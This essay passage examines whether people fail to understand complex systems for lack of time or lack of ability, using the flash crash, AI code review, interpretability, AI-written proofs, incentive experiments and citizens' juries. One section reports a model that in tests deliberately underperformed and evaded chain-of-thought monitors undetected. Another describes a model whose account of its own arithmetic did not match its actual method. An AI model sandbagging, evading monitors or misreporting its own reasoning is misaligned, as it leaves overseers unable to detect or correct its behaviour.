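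This rule is flawed because high volume doesn't necessarily mean many buyers. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders buy these and pass them back and forth among themselves, the volume may rise to 20,000. The program then sells 1,800, though nobody new wants to own them. Something similar happened that afternoon. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

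Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent. The exchange's software then stopped trading in them for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. In the 20 minutes up to 3 pm, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 percent away from what the securities had been worth moments before.

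Twelve days after the crash, the regulators' staff published a 151-page preliminary report. Compliance Week reported that the staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and were still pursuing six main hypotheses and findings. The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after a fall that had lasted four and a half minutes. That account was still incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

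The selling rule fits into one sentence, and specialists could explain most of its effects given five months, but no trader could have done so in four and a half minutes, however well paid. This kind of inability comes entirely from a lack of time, and a five-second pause in trading helped more that afternoon than any amount of study could have.

Software companies now have a slower version of the same problem. Most of them require a colleague to read each proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of pull requests using AI. The study uses records from the company covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

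He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after she began using AI tools, then subtracting the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Average output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but their main estimate is that AI itself raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to read.

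| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The quality of the software does not seem to have collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was busier overall but no more likely to fix bugs. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month. Reviewers don't appear to have given AI-written changes less scrutiny than human-written ones. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody will be able to maintain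 in three years. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

The figures show that the reviewers were short of reading time, with no sign that the code was too difficult for them. Keeping the time per pull request constant would have required about twice as many reviewers, but the company chose to hand much of the reading to software instead. A reviewer with one afternoon to get through a full queue may be unable to understand everything in it. Rational ignorance better describes the company as a whole, since it could have paid for more reading and decided against it. That decision may have been right if the quality really did hold up.

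### Do specialists understand current models?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automatic training process, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers inside them. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out what these numbers do.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular answers. They built a more readable approximation of the model and looked in it for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Then they altered these patterns in the real model to see whether its answer changed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas, which led it to answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California,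 it answered Sacramento.

In another, less reassuring test, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This was a plausible account of how people add, but it did not match the model's own calculation.

This research shows that specialists can understand a fair amount about how a model works, and that better tools can help them understand more, but that they are still far from understanding a model as a whole. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours to analyse. A popular model answers vast numbers of prompts every day, so at that pace specialists could examine only a tiny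 share of its answers, even if all of them were understandable in principle.

An easier method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Developers use other programs to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, and acknowledged that this method had become less reliable. The technical document released with the model describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

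OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection.

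OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model can become better behaved and harder to read at the same time, and a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model has also become better at avoiding them.

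Part of this opacity may be a choice. OpenAI built Astra with a looped Transformer, a design that runs calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no human could follow their models' reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that the design made Astra itself harder to monitor. If developers can choose between more and less readable designs, the most that anyone else can understand depends partly on what they choose.

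### Checking without understanding

People have always used and governed things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and no minister could describe everything that happens in a health service. Requiring people to understand a model's computation would set a higher standard than hospitals or governments have ever met.

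Doctors once prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, but they knew a good deal about what it did. The tablets worked the same way from one year to the next, and patients noticed when their headaches didn't go away. AI-driven systems often lack these advantages. A city can replace its scoring model overnight, and a household that loses its benefits by mistake may be the only one to notice. Astra could also deliberately perform badly in tests without being detected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to, which a tablet cannot do.

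Mathematics offers the best conditions for trusting a result without understanding it. Anyone who follows a simple proof knows both that the claim is true and why. For example, two even numbers always have an even sum because they can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum, 2(a + b), is also a multiple of 2. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, each step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so a computer can check proofs that are far too long for people. If the check succeeds, everyone can be confident of the result, even if nobody understands why it is true.

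Human checking had reached its limits before AI began to write proofs. According to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took hundreds of pages and long computer calculations. The referees spent years on it but couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

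On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from a test with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable.

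A correct proof can still be unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. He had the training and a strong interest in the answer, so rational ignorance is a poor explanation for his failure. Bad writing is a better one, and he might have understood a clearer version of the same proof.

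A successful check also covers only what is in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, so the result probably stands. But anyone who read the paper to learn why the result is true was studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

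Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. A contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the proofs and convinced himself. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more strongly in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that a flood of unreadable manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. Their argument is persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof, but an engineer who only needs to know whether a formula is correct may be satisfied with the computer's check.

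Public decisions seldom allow such an exact check. Suppose a computer proved that the invented city's software never uses a claimant's gender. Even if the proof were flawless, women could still get higher scores if the software counted part-time work, which is more common among women. Residents wouldn't need to follow the proof, but they would need to understand that it rules out only the direct use of gender.

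Whether anyone can understand the 722 manuscripts depends on how many people try. If a specialist needed two weeks for each one, a single reader would take almost 28 years, while a hundred could finish in under 15 weeks. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises money for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. If mathematicians with enough time and pay can then explain the proofs, the main obstacle was a shortage of attention; otherwise, the proofs are beyond them, at least in their present form.

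## Telling the two apart by experiment

To distinguish rational ignorance from an inability to understand, researchers can raise the reward for understanding almost any subject, allow plenty of time to study it, and see whether people understand it better. Paying mathematicians to study AI-written proofs would be a rough version of this test.

If people offered a reward work harder and come to understand, they were rationally ignorant before. If they work harder and still don't understand, they were probably unable to. If they work no harder, the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The reward may have been too small, or people may have believed that they already knew enough or that trying was useless. Researchers therefore have to record effort as well as answers, usually by timing people.

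Offering people money also shows them that there is something to learn, so the test needs a comparison group that hears about the subject and has the same time to study it but gets no reward.

| Condition | People hear of the subject and have time to study it | People also get a large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | Little extra effort, little learned | Effort and understanding both rise |
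| Inability | Understanding stays insufficient, whether or not people try | Effort rises, but understanding stays insufficient |
| Unawareness | Effort and understanding rise | Little further change |

The bottom row applies only to people who could understand the subject and would think it worth their time once they had heard of it. It doesn't fit the man who is sure that the welfare office's software checks only for undeclared income. He may ignore both the information and the money until someone tells him that his answer is wrong.

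A reward can raise the average score even if some or all of the participants are unable to understand the system. Suppose researchers give residents of the invented city six weeks to study the scoring system and then ask them 20 questions, such as whether a particular complaint against it is sound. Twelve correct answers count as sufficient understanding. Unpaid residents average 5, and residents who can earn £500 average 11. Half of the paid residents could have scored 17 while the other half worked just as hard and stayed at 5, in which case only the first half had been rationally ignorant. Or all of the paid residents could have reached 11, with no amount of further study able to take them to 12, in which case they all learned a great deal but are still unable to understand the system. To distinguish these cases, the researchers need to know how many people passed and whether a reward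 of £1,000 would have raised the scores any further.

### Paying for facts

Political scientists have run a version of this test on ordinary political knowledge. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), Prior and Lupia put 14 questions to a nearly random sample of 1,220 American adults, in an online survey during the two weeks before the 2004 presidential election. Most of the questions were about issues the candidates were arguing over, such as the unemployment rate, the share of Americans without health insurance, and how much a family had to earn before John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, would take away its tax cut.

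Prior and Lupia divided the respondents at random into four groups of about 300. Two groups had one minute for each question. The other two had 24 hours for the whole set, so they could look things up or ask somebody. One group in each pair earned $1 for every correct answer.

| Average number correct out of 14 | No pay | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question | 4.5 | 5.0 |
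| 24 hours for all questions | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Compared with respondents who got neither pay nor extra time, those who got only pay gave 11 percent more correct answers, those who got only extra time gave 18 percent more, and those who got both gave 24 percent more. Respondents with pay or extra time also spent longer on the questions, and those who spent longer did better. This is the pattern one would expect from rational ignorance.

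A minute is hardly enough to look anything up, so Prior and Lupia conclude that the money made the one-minute group search their memories harder. Respondents who followed politics some of the time improved from 3.9 correct answers to 5.2 when they were offered money under the one-minute limit. Those who hardly followed politics did not improve, presumably because they had little to remember, but with both money and 24 hours they went from 3.5 to 4.6. Someone who had tested them only with money might have concluded that they couldn't do better.

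Extra time without payment helped almost as much as extra time with it, and the difference between 5.4 and 5.6 could be due to chance. This is slightly awkward for Downs's argument, since an unpaid respondent gained nothing practical from looking up the poverty rate. But the survey promised to show people their scores, and many people like to do well in a quiz. The survey may also have raised questions that some respondents had never thought to ask, in which case their earlier ignorance was unawareness. The experiment can't show how common this was, because all four groups saw the questions.

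Most of the ignorance remained even when respondents had a day to answer and earned a dollar for each correct answer. The average respondent got only 40 percent of the questions right, and fewer than one in five got more than eight right. Random guessing on the ten multiple-choice questions would have produced about 2.3 correct answers. Yet the survey company had made sure that everyone had internet access, and an ordinary adult could have found most of the answers in an afternoon. The eight or so answers that the average respondent still lacked were worth about $8 in total, and most people evidently did not think that was worth an afternoon. Wrong answers are therefore evidence of inability only when the reward was large enough to make people try seriously. Prior and Lupia suggest repeating the experiment with payments from one cent to ten dollars.

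Looking up a fact is also much easier than understanding a system. The length of a senator's term is a single established number, so finding it is enough to answer the question. A resident could likewise look up when the city began scoring claimants and how many homes its inspectors visit. But to judge whether the system is fair to part-time workers, she would have to find several figures, work out which to compare and notice what they leave out. The survey shows that people can find facts about politics when they want to, but it provides little evidence about whether they could make that kind of judgment.

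Payment can also change what people report without changing what they know. American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, each group preferring the answer that flatters its own party. Somin's blog post *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded* discusses experiments in which the political scientists John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber paid some respondents for correct answers to such questions. In the first experiment, the payments reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 percent. In the second, they reduced it by 60 percent, and also paying for "don't know" answers brought the reduction to 80 percent.

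Bullock and his colleagues think many people had answered to support their side, or knew that they didn't know the answer. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Somin quotes, thinks they sincerely believed their first answers and became more careful once mistakes cost them money. Somin finds this more plausible, but the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. However, the additional effect of paying for "don't know" is hard to explain unless some people had been hiding their uncertainty. Paying people to admit ignorance is one way to find out who is guessing and who is certain, which matters for the dispute between Somin and Friedman over whether voters choose to be ignorant.

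The inequality that describes a voter's choice multiplies a reward by her probability of receiving it. Jamieson and Weller (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Certain and Uncertain Incentives on Effort and Knowledge Accuracy* by offering some people a sure payment for correct answers and others only a chance of one. Both offers increased effort and accuracy. When the expected value was the same, as with a sure $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10, the odds made no visible difference. This supports multiplying the reward by its probability, although people may treat very small chances, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote in the city, as no chance at all.

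### A month's income for a right answer

A dollar may be too little to make people think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), therefore offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi up to $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income, for solving a short reasoning problem. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two of another kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. Whether they earned the bonus depended on one of those last two answers.

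People often get these problems wrong. In one problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. If it cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120.

In another problem, people had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive screening test is to have breast cancer. One percent of the women screened at age 40 have the disease, and the test is positive for 80 percent of women who have it and 9.6 percent of women who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so only 8 of the 103 women with positive results, or about 7.8 percent, have cancer. People usually guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. Residents of the city would need the same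 reasoning to work out how many of the claimants with high scores have broken a rule.

A third problem used four cards with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The students saw a 3, an 8, a green card and a brown card, and had to say which they needed to turn over to check the claim that every card with an even number is green on the back. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, but many people choose the green one, which can't disprove the claim.

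The larger bonus made the students try harder. They spent about 39 percent longer on the questions than students who could earn $1.30, who spent no longer than unpaid students.

| Share of correct answers | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer and similar problems, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same problems, in counts of people with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
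| Card problem, with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, about under-age drinking in a bar | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The large bonus also made no difference in a task that measured how far an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students to predict the results before they were published. On average, these forecasters expected the increase from $1.30 to $130 to improve performance by about a quarter.

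Enke and colleagues suggest that solving the difficult problems depends more on "the right way of looking at the problem" than on effort. The bat-and-ball question fits this account because anyone who pauses to add up the prices can see that the obvious answer is wrong, whereas the cancer question has no such simple check. Rewording the card problem helped much more than raising the bonus. About three times as many students solved it when it was set in a bar and they had to decide whose age or drink to check, which is logically the same task. A hundredfold increase in the bonus did not improve results on the abstract version.

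This is the clearest case so far of more effort without more understanding. The evidence is strongest for the two abstract problems, where the data rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. For the more familiar versions, a gain of as much as 14 to 18 points remains possible, so money may help there.

Calling the students unable to solve the problems still goes a little too far. The chance to earn a month's income led them to spend only about 72 more seconds per question, and nobody used all of the 100 minutes available. They may have seen that more thought wouldn't help, or they may have stopped, regardless of the bonus, because they were sure they were right. On the card problems they rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, though well under half of their answers were correct. Telling the students that their first answer was wrong and letting them try again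 would have helped to separate those who couldn't find the right answer from those who didn't know they needed to keep looking.

### Mazes and a fallible guide

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. It may be a habit that people can't help, or it may be a sensible way to save the effort of checking. In the second case, it should become rarer when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences.

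In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right four times out of five. Some also saw an explanation, typically a highlighted line along the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so a participant could catch the mistake by following the line.

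Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. An explanation that highlighted the route made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze that large alone takes much longer than following a highlighted route, so the explanation saved participants the most work there.

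The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it drawn as a line, and about as many as people with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues then made mistakes almost impossible to miss by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

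In the fourth study, 114 people worked on the largest mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. A rough calculation suggests why. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most 20 percentage points, so a check is worth up to 10 cents with the large bonus and 0.2 cents with the small one. The standard pay for these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, a check is worth up to 30 seconds of a participant's time with the large bonus and 0.6 seconds with the small one.

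These results support a cost-benefit account because overreliance changed with difficulty, ease of checking and reward in the way the account predicts. If people trusted machines out of fixed habit, these factors would not have affected overreliance. The final study also supports the account, since people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

But a maze can't reveal a learning ceiling. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they require no expertise, and people in their pilot studies found the right exit 83.5 percent of the time. Anyone who can follow a path can solve a large maze with enough patience, so failures can only come from carelessness or a lack of effort. The experiment would therefore have shown a cost-benefit pattern whether or not people have ceilings on other tasks.

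The explanations were also unusually accurate, always showing exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A language model's explanation of how it added two numbers can describe carrying the one when the model used quite a different method. Following that explanation carefully would not reveal how the model got its answer.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

More recent experiments use real language models, whose wrong answers sound as fluent as their right ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, which the researchers had picked because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

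In the third experiment, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". A reminder of these rules appeared with every question.

| Share of all questions | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
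| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Under these rules, people with money at stake and access to the AI stood to lose about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

Because access to the AI was randomly assigned, the groups must have known about the same amount about films. Participants without the AI got 27 or 28 percent of answers right, while those with the AI and no stakes got 11 percent, so many of their mistakes came from following the AI and not from a lack of knowledge. Adding stakes closed about a third of the gap, and participants asked the AI for help 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity".

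The same stakes did not improve accuracy among people without the AI, who could not work out the colour of a turtle they had never seen. The stakes only made them more willing to admit that they didn't know. The fourth experiment, where the AI's answer appeared unprompted, had much the same result. In the second experiment, however, stakes also raised accuracy slightly among people without the AI, from 28 to 33 percent.

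Reasoning problems allow a stricter test because people can check the answer for themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave participants seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Many participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI solved 46 percent of the problems. Those with the AI solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong.

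Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 percent versus 65), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. The group without the AI did much better on the same problems, so at least some participants must have been able to solve problems they got wrong. Shaw and Nave's third experiment added payments for correct answers and told people after each problem whether they had been right. These changes improved performance, but people still did worse when the AI was wrong.

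Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, as did those who trusted AI less. The first finding is consistent with a limit on ability and the second with a decision not to check, though a correlation can't establish either.

Money had less effect on people paid to judge answers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) than on participants in the maze experiments. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve raters' overall accuracy, whether they worked alone or with AI assistance. Among raters working alone, accuracy on the harder cases, those the AI had judged wrongly, rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent with the bonus, which was only just statistically significant. The bonus did not reduce overreliance among raters with AI assistance.

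The difference may arise because checking a maze means following a line, while checking a claim means finding evidence and deciding whether to believe it. A bonus makes people search more but may not improve how they judge what they find. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of incentives and overreliance, notes that bonuses don't reliably improve performance even without AI, and that researchers know little about how they work when people also receive AI advice.

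These experiments fairly consistently find that ordinary people working for small sums often accept wrong answers they could have rejected, and that money corrects only part of this. None of them shows how well specialists with weeks to spare and much to gain can check the work of a current AI system. The mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts come closer to that situation, but nobody assigned them at random to different rewards or deadlines.

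### Training and groups

When people try hard on a test and still fail, their inability may reflect only a lack of training. The students in Nairobi who got the cancer problem wrong might have solved it after a ten-minute lesson on turning percentages into counts of people. Success rates were higher when the researchers did the conversion for them. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* likewise found that payments for accuracy improved people's judgements only a little, and that access to a simple form of the rule needed for a problem helped separately.

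Researchers can add a group that gets lessons as well as money. If its members succeed, they were able to learn, and those who got only money lacked training. If they fail, the lessons may have been too short or badly taught, so even repeated failures can't prove that they could never learn. For a claimant with six weeks to appeal, though, it is enough to know whether any lessons she could complete in that time would work.

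All the experiments above also tested people one at a time, and a group may succeed where most of its members fail. Only about 14 percent of the students in Nairobi solved the abstract card problem, even for a month's income. In a group of ten such students, the chance that at least one could solve it would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78 percent. The group would then have the answer if the others recognised it as correct when that student explained it.

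A group might outvote a member who has the right answer, since most students were sure of their wrong ones. With a card problem, someone could settle the argument by turning over the cards. Residents arguing about whether the scoring system is fair have no such easy check, so a group's limit depends on how its members share and test what they know, as well as on the ability of its best member. To measure that limit, researchers would have to give whole groups the reward, the time and the lessons, and compare them with people working alone.

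## Paying people to pay attention

Paid attention means giving people public money or paid time to study a system they would otherwise ignore. One existing form is the citizens' jury, in which a few dozen people, roughly representative of the population, are paid to spend several days hearing experts and then answer a question about public policy. Organisers rarely compare these juries with people studying alone.

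On Downs's account, a voter learns only if p × d × B is greater than C, where p is the chance that her vote decides and C is what learning costs her. If someone offers her a payment S for learning, the condition becomes

p × d × B + S > C

A city that wants informed residents can therefore lower C, for example by publishing two clear pages instead of a 300-page annex. It can also raise p by letting fewer people decide, or set S high enough to cover the difference.

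Reducing the time it takes to become informed is the cheapest of these options, but it rarely goes far enough, since even five minutes of a resident's time are worth more than the tenth of a penny she can expect to gain. A chatbot could summarise the report in one minute, but Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, warns that people who let AI filter and summarise political information may come to trust it too much. The experiments in which people copied a chatbot's wrong answers about films suggest that the danger is real.

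### A jury of 51

Suppose the invented city lets a jury of 51 residents decide by majority whether to keep the scoring system. A juror decides the outcome when the other 50 split 25 to 25. If those 50 vote as if by tossing coins, every combination of votes is equally likely. About 126 trillion of the roughly 1,126 trillion combinations are even splits, so p is about 11 percent. The juror's expected gain from learning is then 0.11 × 0.2 × £500, or about £11, compared with a tenth of a penny in a city-wide vote. Learning still costs her £183, so the city has to pay her about £172.

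| Who decides | Chance that one person's choice decides | Her gain from learning | Payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 residents | 1 in 100,000 | £0.001 | £183 | £36.6 million |
| A jury of 51 | 11% | £11 | £172 | £8,800 |
| A jury of 11 | 25% | £25 | £158 | £1,700 |
| One resident | 100% | £100 | £83 | £83 |

Even a resident who decided alone would gain only £100 from nine hours of study, so if she cared only about her own money, she would still need to be paid £83 more. Most of the saving comes from having fewer people to pay, rather than from giving each of them a bigger say.

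The result is very different for a juror who cares a little about her neighbours. If she values a pound for someone else as much as 5 pence for herself, an 11 percent chance of deciding a £100 million question makes the reading worth over £100,000 to her. Serving on the jury gives her enough reason to study, but she may be unable to take the time off work without the payment.

The coin-toss assumption may overstate each juror's importance. If the other 50 each had a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, they would split evenly only about once in 700 votes, and her private gain would fall to 14 pence. The bill would rise only slightly, to about £9,300. But a majority vote of 51 such jurors would be right more than 99 percent of the time without their reading anything, so the city would have little reason to pay them. Paid study is worth much more when people's mistakes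 are not independent, for instance because most have read the same misleading headline.

A juror could also take the £172 and not pay attention. In principle, the city should pay her for what she learns, as Prior and Lupia did when they paid a dollar for each correct answer. But most of the £183 is the value of her time, which she has already given up by attending. Listening takes only a little extra effort, and the £11 may be enough to make up for that.

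### Compulsory voting

Some democracies require everyone to vote, but Downs's inequality gives little reason to expect that this will lead people to inform themselves, as supporters have long hoped. A fine makes it more expensive to stay at home, but it doesn't make one vote more likely to decide the election or the issues quicker to study. Because the ballot is secret, as The American Prospect points out, the state can only penalise people for not handing in a ballot paper, and they can hand in a blank one.

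Three Canadian political scientists tested the idea on newly eligible voters during a 2007 provincial election in Quebec. They offered some participants $25 to take two tests on civic affairs and offered the others $25 to take the tests and vote. *The Clueless Voter* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009) reports that both groups answered about 28 percent of the political questions correctly on the first test and about 43 percent on the second. Because both groups improved by about the same amount, the improvement can't be attributed to the voting requirement.

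Singh (2024) reviewed the research and found little evidence that compulsory voting makes people better informed. An experiment in San Francisco did find such an effect among people who would lose a $25 gift card if they didn't vote. In Brazil, where voting is compulsory only between certain ages, one study found that people just inside the age limits watched more television news, but another found no gain in knowledge. Studies in Argentina, Peru and Austria found no increase in political interest or information. In Peru, most of the people who turned out because of a larger fine seem to have cast invalid votes.

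Comparisons between countries look more favourable to compulsory voting. In a post for LSE (2015), Jill Sheppard reported that political knowledge is more evenly spread where governments strictly enforce it. Her data, which Quartz describes, come from 133 election studies in 47 countries. Where enforcement was strict, people who did well on three factual questions came from all educational backgrounds, while elsewhere the well educated tended to know much more. This may be a real benefit of compulsory voting, but countries with strict enforcement differ from others in many ways, and the studies within single countries are better at ruling those differences out. A city that wants informed decisions about its scoring system will probably get more from paying a few people to study the system than from making everybody vote on it.

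### What paid jurors understood about AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries jointly with health researchers. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wanted to know what the public thought before they wrote guidance for organisations. *Project explAIn* (ICO, 2019) describes the juries, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) analyses their votes and discussions.

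Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 each, plus £25 for expenses. If each day lasted seven hours, the £500 came to about £14 an hour. The money seems to have attracted people who might not have responded to an appeal to public spirit. There were 451 applicants, and 32 of the 36 jurors had found the advertisement on a job website. Only two came through a volunteering website, although the organisers used one only in Coventry. The organisers turned away applicants who had expert knowledge of AI, and matched the jurors to the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity and education.

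The jurors spent two days hearing from four experts. One covered the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one covered the law, and the other two argued opposite sides. The jurors then discussed four hypothetical uses of AI and chose among three systems for each.

| Votes out of 36 | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
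| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Their reasons were sensible. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to challenge the decision or do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. One juror pointed out that kidney data would favour people who were already healthier, since patients too ill for a transplant would hardly appear in it. Another predicted that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right, and later experiments measured this overreliance. People who can make such points about what a system does and whom it might harm can give reasons for objecting to it.

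This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of learning than a test would have been. Van der Veer and colleagues report the jurors' votes and arguments without comparing what jurors knew before and after. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, quotes a Coventry juror as saying "now I feel like quite an expert". Confidence is not good evidence of learning, though, because people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers also felt more confident. The organisers also told the jurors how accurate each system was, which can be hard to find out. In Rotterdam, even reporters who had the model and its training data could not work out how accurate it was for different groups. The juries therefore show that ordinary people can weigh up known facts about AI, but not whether they could have established those facts themselves.

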